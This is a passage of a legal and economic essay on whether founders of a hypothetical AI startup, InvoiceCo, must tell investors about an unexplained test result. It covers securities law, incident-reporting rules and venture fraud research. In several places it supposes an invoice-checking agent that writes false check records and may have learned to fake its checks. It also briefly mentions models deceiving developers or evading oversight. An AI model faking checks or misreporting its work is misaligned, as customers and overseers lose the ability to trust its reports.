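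Founders in Britain may also have more at stake personally. Since 2023, only the company gives warranties under the British model contract, as is usual in the United States, but many investors still want the founders to give them too. Shoosmiths' *BVCA one year on from introducing the new model documents* found that the number of its deals in which both the company and the founders gave warranties fell by 11% over twelve months, but the vast majority of earlier-stage deals still required both to give them. The firm expects founders who are personally liable to be more involved in disclosure and to disclose more. DWF's *Limitations of liability in venture capital transactions* (2024) puts the typical cap on a founder's liability at a multiple of their salary, while the company's cap is usually the sum invested plus the cost of recovering it.

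InvoiceCo might not get the British terms even in London. The trade body wrote the documents for Series A rounds and advises against using them for a Series B (Mackay, 2025, *BVCA publishes new versions of its model investment documents*). The 2025 edition also has more wording in square brackets, which usually mark the parts that the two sides are expected to negotiate.

### When silence becomes fraud

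Rule 10b-5, the federal rule against securities fraud, applies whatever the contract covers. It prohibits anyone buying or selling securities from misstating a material fact, or from leaving one out if that makes their other statements misleading. Pollman explains that an investor who sues must also show that the seller had a wrongful state of mind, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

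The Supreme Court defined "material" in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about information for a shareholder vote. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, or that it would have significantly changed the "total mix" of information available. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court applied this test to Rule 10b-5 and added that the materiality of a possible event depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter.

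That suits a safety anomaly quite well. Suppose the fund pays $40 million for a fifth of InvoiceCo, valuing the company at $200 million. If there is a 20% chance that the agent has learned to fake checks, and this would halve the company's value, the expected loss is 10%, so the fund is overpaying by about $4 million. Most investors would want to know that. If there is a 2% chance of a problem that would take a tenth off the value, the fund is overpaying by only $80,000. Courts do not calculate this literally, and InvoiceCo's engineers could not give them the probabilities anyway. But the example shows why a test result can be material even before the company knows what the problem is.

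An anomaly can be material even if it has occurred only a few times. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court declined to require statistical significance, because reasonable investors act on weaker evidence. InvoiceCo therefore could not dismiss the 6 runs merely because there were so few.

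However, a company may still be allowed to keep quiet about a material fact. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, and a new international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened demand for it. Investors complained that the company had failed to discuss the limit in its filings. The court held unanimously that the part of Rule 10b-5 about misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions, where the seller says nothing at all on a subject. It compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

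The ruling still leaves some risk for a founder who says nothing. The court did not decide whether an omission could count as a fraudulent scheme under other parts of the rule, and state law sometimes requires disclosure where federal law does not. Directors also have duties to shareholders, and a company that lists its shares faces stricter rules about omissions in its prospectus. In an ordinary private round, though, the founders' legal risk depends mainly on what they have said.

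| What InvoiceCo does after the test | NVCA contract | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about reliability, and nobody asks | Probably no breach, unless the fault could seriously damage the business | Generally lawful |
| Tells the investor in a call that the agent checks every invoice | Probably no breach, because the statement is outside the contract | Probably unlawful if the 6 runs are material |
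| Gets a request for all recent test results and leaves out the latest | Breach | Probably unlawful if the 6 runs are material, because the investor will think the set is complete |
| Says it knows of no unexplained behaviour | Probably no breach, unless the statement is in the contract or a certificate | Probably unlawful if the 6 runs are material |
| Describes the 6 runs accurately in the disclosure schedule | No breach | Lawful |

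The pitch deck is a harder case. The founders may have sent the investor a slide saying that the agent checks every invoice, and believed it at the time. The test has since given them reason to doubt the claim, but the investor may still be relying on it when it pays. American courts disagree about how far a company must update a statement that was true when made. The founders can avoid the problem by correcting the slide in one email. If they show the slide again uncorrected, they are making a new statement that they now have reason to doubt.

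Saying nothing is also harder than it sounds. InvoiceCo sells a product that checks invoices, and its founders will spend weeks talking to investors about how well it does so. They could talk only about the market's size and the team's quality, but an investor would probably notice the omission.

### Whether private companies escape scrutiny

Pollman argues that Rule 10b-5 works much less well for private companies than for listed ones. When a listed company misleads the market, its shareholders can sue together, and courts let them presume that the false information affected the share price. Private shares have no public price, and their buyers may have heard different things and bought for different reasons, which makes their claims hard to combine. The company may also have no money left by the time anyone discovers the deception. These obstacles keep class actions out of the private market,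 and Pollman sees no sign that government enforcement has grown to make up for their absence. Large sums are involved, since private and other unregistered offerings in the United States raised more than $3 trillion in 2017.

The usual reply is that venture investors can protect themselves. A fund can ask questions, hire engineers, demand warranties or decline to invest. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), holding that buyers who could "fend for themselves" did not need the protection of a registered offering.

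This is a good answer for the fund in InvoiceCo's round, which is paying $40 million, has lawyers, and could learn about the 6 runs by asking one well-chosen question. It deserves little sympathy if it doesn't ask. The answer is much less convincing for the other people Pollman worries about. Employees may hold share options and know less about the company than its investors do. Savers may own a small piece through a pension or mutual fund. Customers have no shares, and nobody negotiated a disclosure schedule for them. Pollman would increase government enforcement first, and also suggests giving startup employees more information.

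Federal authorities have brought fraud cases over AI startups' claims about what their products can do. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million for an app that supposedly used AI to complete online purchases. According to the prosecutors, the real automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere made the purchases by hand. The SEC also brought a civil case.

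The Nate case was legally easy to bring because the founder had allegedly made specific claims, the company had figures that contradicted them, and investors lost their money. InvoiceCo's agent, by contrast, does what its founders say it does in 99.4% of test runs, and nobody can yet explain the rest. American authorities appear never to have publicly charged a private AI company with fraud for keeping unexplained model behaviour from its investors. Companies may seldom do this, or outsiders may not find out when they do. Such a case would also be legally difficult unless the founders had said something misleading. For now, founders have reason to fear prosecution for lying about a product but little guidance on the legal risk of staying silent about an anomaly.

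### Who must report to the authorities

United States law mostly does not make companies report dangerous model behaviour publicly, so investors may not learn about it from public reports. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad legal requirement for developers to disclose such behaviour if it has not yet caused concrete harm. A company that finds something alarming in a test may therefore have no clear duty to tell the public. The narrower rules mostly apply to the largest developers or to particular kinds of harm.

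| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | InvoiceCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train very large models, using more than 10^26 computing operations | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Developers of similarly large models | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Not covered |
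| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", a label the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Serious incidents | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring or education | Serious incidents | Probably not covered |
| SEC cybersecurity rule | Listed companies | Material cybersecurity incidents, within four business days of deciding that they are material | Not covered |
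| State data breach laws | Companies that expose certain personal data | The breach | Covered only if data leaks |

California's law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The duty to report incidents depends instead on the computing power used in training, so a startup with almost no revenue may have to report if it trains a large enough model. Few startups can afford to. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, or three and a half times InvoiceCo's whole round. Like most AI startups, InvoiceCo builds on a model that another company trained.

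Even a company above the threshold would not have to report something like the 6 false records. California's definition of a critical safety incident does include a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, which comes closer to covering safety anomalies than most laws do. But the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law limits that term to events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a few unchecked invoices fall far short of that. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, so an investor would have to ask the company for a copy.

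The European rules on serious incidents also apply only when there is harm, for example to people's health, property or fundamental rights. Orrick lists healthcare, education, employment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses of AI, and checking invoices is not obviously one of them. A startup that used the same agent to screen job applicants would need to check the rules more carefully, however small it was.

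Congress may eventually lower the threshold for reporting. Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if no one had been hurt. Another proposal would make companies show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. Neither had become law when Merken and Scarcella wrote in September 2026.

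InvoiceCo therefore has no duty to report the 6 runs to any of these authorities. It does have to be careful about its advertising, because the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that make inaccurate claims about their safeguards or conceal known dangers. If InvoiceCo's website still promises that the agent checks every invoice, the founders should probably correct that page before they consider California law.

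## Why a founder may gain by saying nothing

In an ordinary private round, the law mostly lets InvoiceCo's founders say nothing about the 6 false records, so their decision depends largely on how much they would gain by staying silent. A simple calculation suggests that a founder can gain even if a hidden fault could ruin the company, as long as nobody knows yet whether the fault is serious.

### The choice in numbers

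All figures here are illustrative. Suppose a founder's shares are worth $50 million if the round closes and $5 million if it fails. If the founder says nothing, the round has a 95% chance of closing. If the founder discloses the 6 runs, the chance drops to 70%, because some investors won't invest when there is a problem that nobody can explain. The fault has a 10% chance of being serious. A serious fault that stays hidden eventually makes the shares worthless, but after disclosure the engineers fix it at no cost.

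Disclosure gives the founder a 70% chance of $50 million and a 30% chance of $5 million, which averages $36.5 million. If the founder stays silent, the average is $47.75 million if the fault is harmless and nothing if it is serious. With a 10% chance that the fault is serious, silence is worth $43.0 million on average, about $6.5 million more than disclosure.

The founder gains by saying nothing unless the chance of a serious fault is above about 24%. A liquidation preference raises that threshold to about 26%. If the round fails, the founders have to sell the company, and earlier investors may take all the proceeds under their preferences, leaving the founder with nothing instead of $5 million. The effect is small in this example because nearly all of the founder's money depends on the round closing anyway.

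The investor's reaction matters much more. At a 10% risk, the founder does better to disclose if the round would still have more than about an 84% chance of closing. An investor could also stay in the deal but ask for a lower price. If the round were still 95% likely to close, the founder would do better to disclose as long as the shares lost less than about 10% of their value. Investors known to renegotiate rather than withdraw should therefore hear more bad news.

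In this example, silence pays only because the founder doesn't know whether the fault is serious. A founder who knew it was serious would disclose it, since $36.5 million is better than nothing, and one who knew it was harmless would have little to disclose. The founder would do even better to find the cause before closing and disclose the fault only if it proved serious. That would be worth $46.6 million on average, but InvoiceCo has six weeks and its engineers may need longer.

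### What outsiders stand to lose

Now suppose a serious hidden fault also costs customers and other outsiders $100 million. At a 10% risk, their expected loss is $10 million. The founder still gains $6.5 million from silence, but the founder and the outsiders together lose $3.5 million.

| Chance that the fault is serious | Founder's payoff from silence | Founder's payoff from disclosure | Payoff from silence minus harm to outsiders |
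|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $45.4 million | $36.5 million | $40.4 million |
| 10% | $43.0 million | $36.5 million | $33.0 million |
| 20% | $38.2 million | $36.5 million | $18.2 million |
| 30% | $33.4 million | $36.5 million | $3.4 million |

If everyone's dollars count equally, disclosure becomes the better choice once the risk passes about 8%. Between 8% and 24%, staying silent benefits the founder but leaves everyone worse off in total. This range is probably wider, because the table treats a failed round as a pure loss, even though the fund would still have its $40 million and could invest it in another company.

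The calculation leaves out a lot, most importantly that the engineers might repair a serious fault without telling anyone outside the company. This presumably happens with many odd test results. No customer would be hurt, but the investor would have paid without knowing about the problem. The investor might also find the 6 runs on its own. If it then withdrew and left the founder with $5 million, silence would no longer benefit the founder once the chance of discovery exceeded about 17%.

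Nobody at InvoiceCo can measure the 10% either. Founders tend to be optimists, and one who guesses 10% when the true figure is 30% will choose silence and lose about $3 million on average as a result. A cautious founder has no clear reason to prefer disclosure. Silence carries a 10% risk of getting nothing, but it also gives the founder an 85.5% chance of the full $50 million, compared with 70% after disclosure.

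### Why investors do not assume the worst

A founder gains nothing by staying silent if investors assume that any founder who says nothing has something to hide. According to a famous economic argument, sensible buyers assume this.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a single seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can say nothing or understate the number, but cannot lie. If a box held three apples, the seller would say "at least three", because that would fetch a higher price than silence. Buyers therefore conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. By the same reasoning, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. The seller therefore gains nothing by withholding the true number.

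Paul Milgrom published a similar result in the same year. Economists call it unravelling. The best seller discloses to stand out, then the next best does the same, until only the worst is silent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the assumptions behind this result, including that disclosure is free, that sellers know their own quality and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. In Grossman's example, buyers also know that the seller has counted the apples, and they can check any claim cheaply after the sale.

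InvoiceCo's investor doesn't know whether the company has run a test big enough to reveal a rare fault. The founders also can't easily prove a clean record. They could show the investor 1,000 perfect runs, but they would struggle to prove that they had run no other tests.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye examined why managers withhold facts that would not help a competitor. In one of his explanations, investors cannot tell whether a manager knows anything, so a manager who withholds bad news can pass for one who has no news.

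Imagine 100 startups like InvoiceCo. Half have a fault that makes them worth $160 million, and the other half have no fault and are worth $200 million. Only 40 have tested enough to know. The 20 that found nothing show their results and get $200 million. The other 80 say nothing. They are the 60 that never tested, worth $180 million on average, and the 20 that found a fault. An investor who can't tell these 80 apart will pay the average, $175 million. Each company that hides a fault gains $15 million, and the companies that haven't tested lose an average of $5 million each.

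If all 100 had tested, only the faulty ones would be silent, and they would get $160 million whether they disclosed or not. Silence should therefore become more suspicious as testing gets cheaper and investors come to expect it. An investor can speed this up by asking whether the company has run such a test. A founder who has run one can choose not to mention it, but answering "no" would be a lie and might be fraud under Rule 10b-5.

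People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the other players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Venture investors are more experienced than most participants in experiments, but they get poor feedback. They may wait years to learn how an investment turned out, and they may never learn what the founder knew at the time of the investment.

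Founders who share test results can still choose uninformative ones. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers decide what information to produce. A statement that InvoiceCo's agent "passed its internal evaluation" reports this kind of result.

### Why a duty to disclose may discourage testing

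Requiring founders to disclose what they find may lead them to look less hard. Dranove and Jin trace this argument to Matthews and Postlewaite in 1985 and to Steven Shavell in 1994, and give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish all the findings.

In the example of the 100 startups, a company that tests when disclosure is voluntary has an even chance of raising its price from $175 million to $200 million. If the news is bad, it keeps quiet and still gets $175 million, so testing is worth $12.5 million on average, before its cost. Under a duty to disclose, a company that tests gets either $200 million or $160 million, an average of $180 million. An investor would pay the same $180 million for a company that hadn't tested, because silence would no longer be a bad sign. The sale price therefore gives the company no reason to test.

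Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyze this for firms that sell risky products to consumers. In their model, firms that must disclose what they learn still benefit from testing, because they can adjust their prices to the results, but they always benefit less than if they could stay silent. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and more good news, while mandatory disclosure makes firms reveal the bad news they have. Either rule can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which.

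In the basic version of the theory, the choice of rule makes no difference if firms must pay for all the harm their products do. Customers know they will be compensated, so they don't need to know the risk. This assumes that the firm can pay, but a startup whose product has done $100 million of damage may have almost no assets left.

*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) is less critical of a duty to disclose than its reputation suggests. Shavell concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to gather information, and that sellers should be required to disclose what they know. Some information only helps a seller get a better price, and society gains nothing from the effort of collecting it. But Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that a compulsory rule no longer gives the ideal result when owners know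 more than buyers even before the owners investigate. InvoiceCo's founders have that advantage because they built the agent.

A duty to disclose probably wouldn't stop InvoiceCo from testing, because it needs an agent that works and large customers will ask for evidence. The duty is more likely to affect what the company does after an odd result. The founders might not authorise a second, larger test, or an engineer might record the 6 runs as "logging noise" and move on. A rule that covered only confirmed faults would encourage this. Stricter enforcement might too. In a working paper from the Nottingham School of Economics, Dahm, González and Porteiro find that it reduces selective reporting but also the search for information.

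Raising the penalty for silence can also backfire. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, finds that sellers may disclose less often when damages go up or they are more likely to get caught, because damages work like insurance for buyers. If investors expect to recover half of any overpayment from a startup that hid a fault, they will pay about $177 million for a silent startup, up from $175 million. A startup whose odd test result leaves it worth $176 million would have disclosed the result before, but now it does better by keeping quiet, even after allowing for damages.

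The result in Dye's 2015 draft, *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, holds only when the seller expects to pay less in damages than the buyer overpaid. If the expected penalty is larger, hiding bad news loses money. In *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes*, Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024) study managers who receive private news at unpredictable times between compulsory reports. They find a middle range of damages in which an increase makes managers switch from withholding some bad news to disclosing everything. In their model, a company's share price falls while managers stay silent, but a private startup has no such price between funding rounds.

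### Money in instalments

Venture funds usually invest in stages so that they can stop if a company does badly. This gives founders a reason to make the company look good just before each funding decision. Cornelli and Yosha (1997), in *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt*, call this "window dressing". In their theory, an entrepreneur financed with a plain mixture of debt and shares always manipulates the early results, because good results make the investor less likely to abandon the project.

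Convertible debt, a loan that the investor can exchange for shares, makes manipulation less attractive. Flattering results may persuade the investor to convert, which leaves the entrepreneur with a smaller share of the company. The preferred shares in American venture deals are similar, because the fund can choose between getting its money back and taking a share of the proceeds. But InvoiceCo's fund would normally make that choice when the company is sold or listed, perhaps years after the 6 runs, so looking too good now poses little risk to the founders.

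A tranched round, where later payments depend on milestones, creates more specific pressure. Suppose again that InvoiceCo gets half of its $40 million now and half when it launches a new version of the agent. It spends $2 million a month, so the first payment lasts ten months, and the launch is due in month eight. If the engineers ask in month eight for three months to study the false records, the company will run out of money before they finish. If it launches on time instead, it gets the second payment even if the agent still has the fault.

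Somebody also has to decide whether the company has reached the milestone. Alon Kapen, a lawyer at Farrell Fritz, explains in *Milestone Money* (2025) that the NVCA contract now suggests certification by the board or an outside party, to reduce gamesmanship. Board certification would do little at InvoiceCo, where the founders have the majority and would be judging their own work. An outside tester would be more useful, provided that the milestone included a standard for the agent's performance.

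Kapen describes a common compromise in which the company repeats only fundamental warranties, such as those on its shares and intellectual property, at later closings. This makes it harder for the investor to back out. It also drops the warranty about adverse changes, the one most likely to cover the false records.

An investor who suspects that a launch was premature may also face a penalty for withholding payment. Foley & Lardner describe an optional clause under which an investor that misses a required payment can have its preferred shares converted to common shares, losing its liquidation preference. The fund would want solid evidence before refusing to pay, and the company has most of it. Tranches can still help candour, because investors often ask for more frequent reports between payments. Those reports could include unexplained test results if the contract listed them.

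### What employees have to lose

The engineer who ran the test may know about the 6 runs before the founders do. The engineer has shares too, and probably a smaller say in what happens next. Startup employees accept lower salaries in exchange for shares that could be worth millions, according to Business Insider. They usually earn the shares over several years, and those who leave early lose any they have not yet earned.

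Suppose the engineer has 0.2% of InvoiceCo, worth $400,000 at the $200 million valuation, and half of it is unvested. If the engineer bypassed the founders and took the results to the investor, the engineer could lose the job and the unvested $200,000. If the round then failed, the vested half would also lose value. The engineer would get no financial reward for being right.

Until 2024, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned under OpenAI's exit agreements. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company required them to sign an agreement never to criticise it. According to her report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, signatories could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, and some had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo.

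Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He was embarrassed by the provision and claimed not to have known about it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, and that it released most of them from the agreements. Quartz notes an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

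Altman's defence overlooks that a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out. However, the agreements covered criticism in general and applied to people who were leaving, and the reports do not identify a particular safety anomaly that the agreements kept from investors. At a startup like InvoiceCo, unvested shares and the hope of a successful round are probably a more common reason for staying quiet.

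Some rounds add to the temptation by letting founders and employees sell some of their shares for cash. If the founder in the example sells $10 million of shares at closing, the founder keeps that money even if the fault later destroys the company. The founder then gains by staying silent as long as the chance of a serious fault is below about 29%, up from 24% without the sale. The sale also carries legal risks, since the fraud rules apply to founders who sell their own shares too.

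### What pulls founders towards candour

Founders also have reasons to speak up, but the calculation already includes some of them. It assumes that a serious hidden fault wipes out the founder's stake, and that loss includes the effects of angry customers and a collapsed share price. Other considerations would have to close the remaining gap of $6.5 million.

Reputation could be worth that much to a founder who expects to raise money many times. Disclosing the 6 runs also makes the founder more believable on everything else, including the claim that the other 994 went well. But silence hurts a founder's reputation only if investors find out that the founder knew. They probably never will if the engineers fix the fault after closing, or if it turns out to be a harmless timeout. Investors who want candour would have to reward founders who disclose, and other founders would have to hear about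 it.

**Personal liability** deters silence more strongly than liability for the company alone. *Liability for Non-Disclosure in Equity Financing* (Choi and Spier, 2022) analyses an entrepreneur who sells shares and may hide bad news from the buyers. If the company pays the damages, investors bear part of them, so the damages may need to exceed the amount investors overpaid for their shares. Smaller damages are enough if the entrepreneur pays them personally. An entrepreneur who has to commit enough personal resources to the venture will disclose bad news without any threat of liability.

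In the InvoiceCo example, though, even if the founder personally paid damages whenever a hidden fault proved serious, those damages would have to reach about $65 million to cancel the gain from silence. If the contract capped the founder's liability at a few years' salary, say $750,000, the expected penalty would be $75,000. Prosecution is a much greater deterrent because a founder can't put a dollar value on a prison sentence, but a founder who stays silent and avoids half-truths is unlikely to face one.

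A possible stock market listing is a weaker influence at this stage. Lawyers will review InvoiceCo's records before it publishes a prospectus, but by then it will probably have replaced the agent several times, and many startups never list. The possibility matters more for a company a year from listing, especially if the fault is still there.

Large customers are probably the most useful influence on InvoiceCo, because they can act on the information. If they know the agent sometimes skips a check, they can have a person review every invoice above $50,000. Polinsky and Shavell point out that when firms have to pay for harm and customers can take precautions, firms gain from disclosing even bad news. If InvoiceCo has promised to reimburse customers for fraudulent invoices its agent missed, it should want them to know about the 6 runs. Once several customers know, the founders can hardly keep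 the runs secret from the new investor, who will call some of those customers for references.

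## Whether venture finance makes concealment more likely

Founders may gain by hiding an odd test result, but nobody appears to have counted the anomalies that AI startups keep from investors, so we don't know how often founders do this or whether they would be more open with other funding. The closest large body of evidence is about fraud. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses lawsuits and investigations involving 614 American startups with venture backing. It finds that venture-backed companies face more fraud suits after listing than comparable companies do, and that fraud is more common where founders control the board. This gives some support to the idea that venture money encourages concealment, but the effects are small in absolute terms and the findings apply only partly to safety anomalies.

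### How the researchers found the cases

The four researchers, all at the University of Toronto, searched SEC releases, Justice Department releases, a register of securities class actions, the legal database Westlaw, and news feeds for venture-backed startups and their founders, and found 2,305 companies. They kept those that had their headquarters in the United States, dated from 2000 or later, and had allegedly begun the fraud before listing or, in the class actions, within two years of it. The remaining 614 had raised a median of $47 million by the time the fraud came to light.

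"Fraud" here means alleged fraud. The researchers class 512 cases as enforced, including settlements in which nobody admitted wrongdoing. Another 85 are suits that a court dismissed or the plaintiff withdrew, and 17 are allegations or investigations known only from the news. Including dismissed suits makes sense because courts often dismiss them on procedural grounds. For example, investors who sued the startup Spartan Micro had agreed to arbitration, so the judge never considered whether their claims were true.

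Dyck and colleagues have since revised the paper to cover 654 startups. The revised abstract repeats the main conclusions but gives no effect sizes, so the effect sizes quoted here come from the February 2026 version, which covers 614 cases.

Among startups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% were involved in a detected fraud at some point. The forum post *YCombinator fraud rates* gives a rough estimate of the same order, with major fraud charges at 3 of the roughly 400 Y Combinator companies worth over $100 million. The share of startups committing fraud in a given year also rose, from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. Dyck and colleagues doubt that tougher regulators explain the rise, since fraud rates fell over the same period at companies owned by private equity funds. But investors may also have become more willing to sue. *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* (Epstein,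 2026) describes work by the law professors Abe Cable and Emily Strauss, who find that lawsuits involving venture investors are far more common than people assumed.

### The comparison with other newly listed companies

Venture-backed startups attract more attention than other private companies, so their frauds are probably easier to detect. For a fairer comparison, the researchers looked at 4,094 companies that had gone public since 2002, all of which faced the same disclosure rules and the same lawyers looking for cases. Within two years of listing, 8.6% of the venture-backed companies had faced a class action that courts did not dismiss, compared with 3.4% of the others.

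Some of this gap arises because venture funds favour certain industries and fast-growing companies. Among the 1,707 companies with enough data, the researchers estimate a gap of 4.4 percentage points after adjusting for industry, year, size and growth, or about 4 more lawsuits per 100 listings. They describe this as "54% more likely", which is the gap divided by the average rate for all these companies, 8.1%, rather than by the rate for those without venture backing. If 39% of these companies had venture backing, as in the full sample, the two rates would be about 10.8% and 6.4%, and the venture-backed rate would be 69% higher.

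The estimates in Dyck and colleagues' paper don't really support their further claim that the gap comes mainly from 2013 to 2023, when founders had gained more control over their companies. The adjusted gap was 4.5 points in 2002–2012 and 4.3 points in 2013–2023. The earlier estimate is based on only 501 companies and is too imprecise to exclude zero, but it gives no evidence that the gap was smaller then. The check on settlements above $3 million is also hard to interpret. Its results match the main results to the last digit, so the paper presumably includes the wrong table.

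The comparison largely rules out the explanation that venture-backed companies merely have to disclose more or are more visible, but it doesn't rule out differences in their shares. Class actions tend to follow sharp falls in price, and a young technology company's shares may fall sharply without any fraud. The researchers tried to account for hidden differences by using the supply of venture capital in a company's home state as a stand-in for venture backing. This gave a gap of 19 percentage points, which is hard to believe when the average rate in the sample was about 11%. States with plenty of venture capital may also have many lawyers who bring such suits.

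### Boards, investors and liquidation preferences

The researchers then asked which venture-backed startups commit fraud. They followed 78,852 startups from founding until any alleged fraud began or the company closed or exited. The data covered 769,016 company-years and included 519 alleged frauds, or about 67 per 100,000 company-years. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how this rate varies with the board and the investors, holding constant the industry, year, valuation, money raised and several other factors.

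| Feature of the startup | Average frauds per 100,000 company-years | Associated change | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder-controlled board | 67 | +59 | +88% |
| The same, in companies that had raised at least $10 million | 137 | +71 | +52% |
| The same, leaving out class actions | 51 | +24 | +47% |
| Investors own 10 percentage points less | 67 | +15 | +22% |
| One more investor than the average of 3.8 | 67 | +6 | +8% |
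| Other investors, such as hedge funds and angels, are 10 points more of the total | 67 | +6 | +8% |
| High liquidation preferences cover 10 points more of the money raised | 67 | +10 | +15% |

The $10 million row best fits InvoiceCo, which has a founder-controlled board and a $40 million round. An extra 71 detected frauds per 100,000 company-years is about 7 more per 1,000 companies over ten years. An investor who avoided every founder-controlled board because of this would turn away many honest founders.

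*Venture capital has a fraud problem*, an article for the corporate governance institute ECGI, calls fraud "the predictable outcome" of a market that gives founders too much freedom. Fraud at a single company is still very hard to predict. Board and investor features have 5.6 times the explanatory power of founders' education, age, sex and experience, but they explain only 0.016% of the variation in fraud. Because rare events are always hard to predict, the features can still be important, but they are too weak to identify a dishonest founder.

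The usual margin of error around the 88% is also wide, from about 35% to 140%. Nearly all the class actions concern listed companies. Excluding them leaves the cases most like InvoiceCo's, but the estimate falls to 47% and its margin of error includes zero.

The researchers also compared each company with itself at other times, and the effect of founder control got larger. This is good evidence against the explanation that some founders are dishonest from the start and also insist on controlling the board. But the comparison can't rule out a third factor that causes both changes. For example, if a startup suddenly becomes fashionable, its founders may win an extra board seat and begin to exaggerate in the same year.

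This test works less well for the number of investors. The record of a fraudulent company stops in the year the fraud starts, so anything that normally grows with time will be at its highest in that year. For class actions, the researchers set the start of the fraud to the year of listing, when a company usually has most of its investors. This problem affects founder control less, because founders tend to lose board seats as a company raises more money.

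A more serious doubt is that board control may affect whether investors sue. Investors who control the board can quietly replace a founder they catch lying, while investors with a minority of the seats may have to sue. Founder-controlled companies would then appear in court more often even if their founders lied no more than others. Dyck and colleagues argue that board control shouldn't affect whether regulators detect a fraud, because regulators can barely see a startup's internal arrangements. That may be true of regulators, but it doesn't apply to investors, who know exactly who controls the board.

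The result on liquidation preferences provides little evidence about InvoiceCo. It concerns preferences of more than the amount invested, such as $80 million on a $40 million investment, and these covered only about 3% of the money raised. In theory, they encourage founders to gamble by leaving them little unless the company does extremely well. An ordinary preference creates a similar incentive, but the researchers did not test it separately. The revised abstract no longer mentions liquidation preferences.

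### Hot markets and second chances

Startups that raise their first venture round in a hot market are more likely to commit fraud later, according to one study. It measured heat by how high valuations were, relative to the money raised, in the startup's sector that year. On average, 0.91% of startups were later involved in a detected fraud. The figure was about 1.15% for startups whose first round came in a market one standard deviation hotter than average.

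Valuations might be high because a sector is promising, so the researchers also looked at how much money buyout funds had raised in earlier years. Pension funds and other limited partners often give money to buyout and venture funds together, which can heat up the venture market for reasons unrelated to the startups in it. With this method, the increase was much larger, to about 2.2%. The exact size is doubtful, but there was an increase with both methods.

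When money is plentiful, investors check founders less and also give up more control. *The political economy of venture capital* (Kampmann, 2026) describes how newer venture firms backed founder control to win deals from established ones. Hot markets may therefore account for some of the founder-controlled boards and some of the fraud.

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that investors punish founders after an accusation of fraud. They matched each accused founder with a similar one who had never been accused. Over the following six years, the accused founders started an average of 0.017 more venture-backed companies than the others, a difference that is not statistically significant. Only 77 of the 614 cases include a criminal case, so the result mostly concerns people who were never convicted, and funds may reasonably back a founder whose earlier company settled a weak lawsuit. Still, if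 a public accusation of fraud does so little damage, InvoiceCo's founders have little reason to worry about how investors might react to learning years later about the 6 false records.

### From fraud to unexplained results

Most of these frauds are very different from staying silent about an anomaly. About 70% of the SEC cases involved false financial information, and only 24% involved false claims about a product. Charlie Javice, who founded the student finance company Frank, told the bank JPMorgan that Frank had about 4.25 million users when it had closer to 300,000. The charges against Nate's founder are an example of what Nisli (2026) describes as AI-washing. Founders who do this know that their claims are false, whereas InvoiceCo's founders don't yet know the truth about their anomaly.

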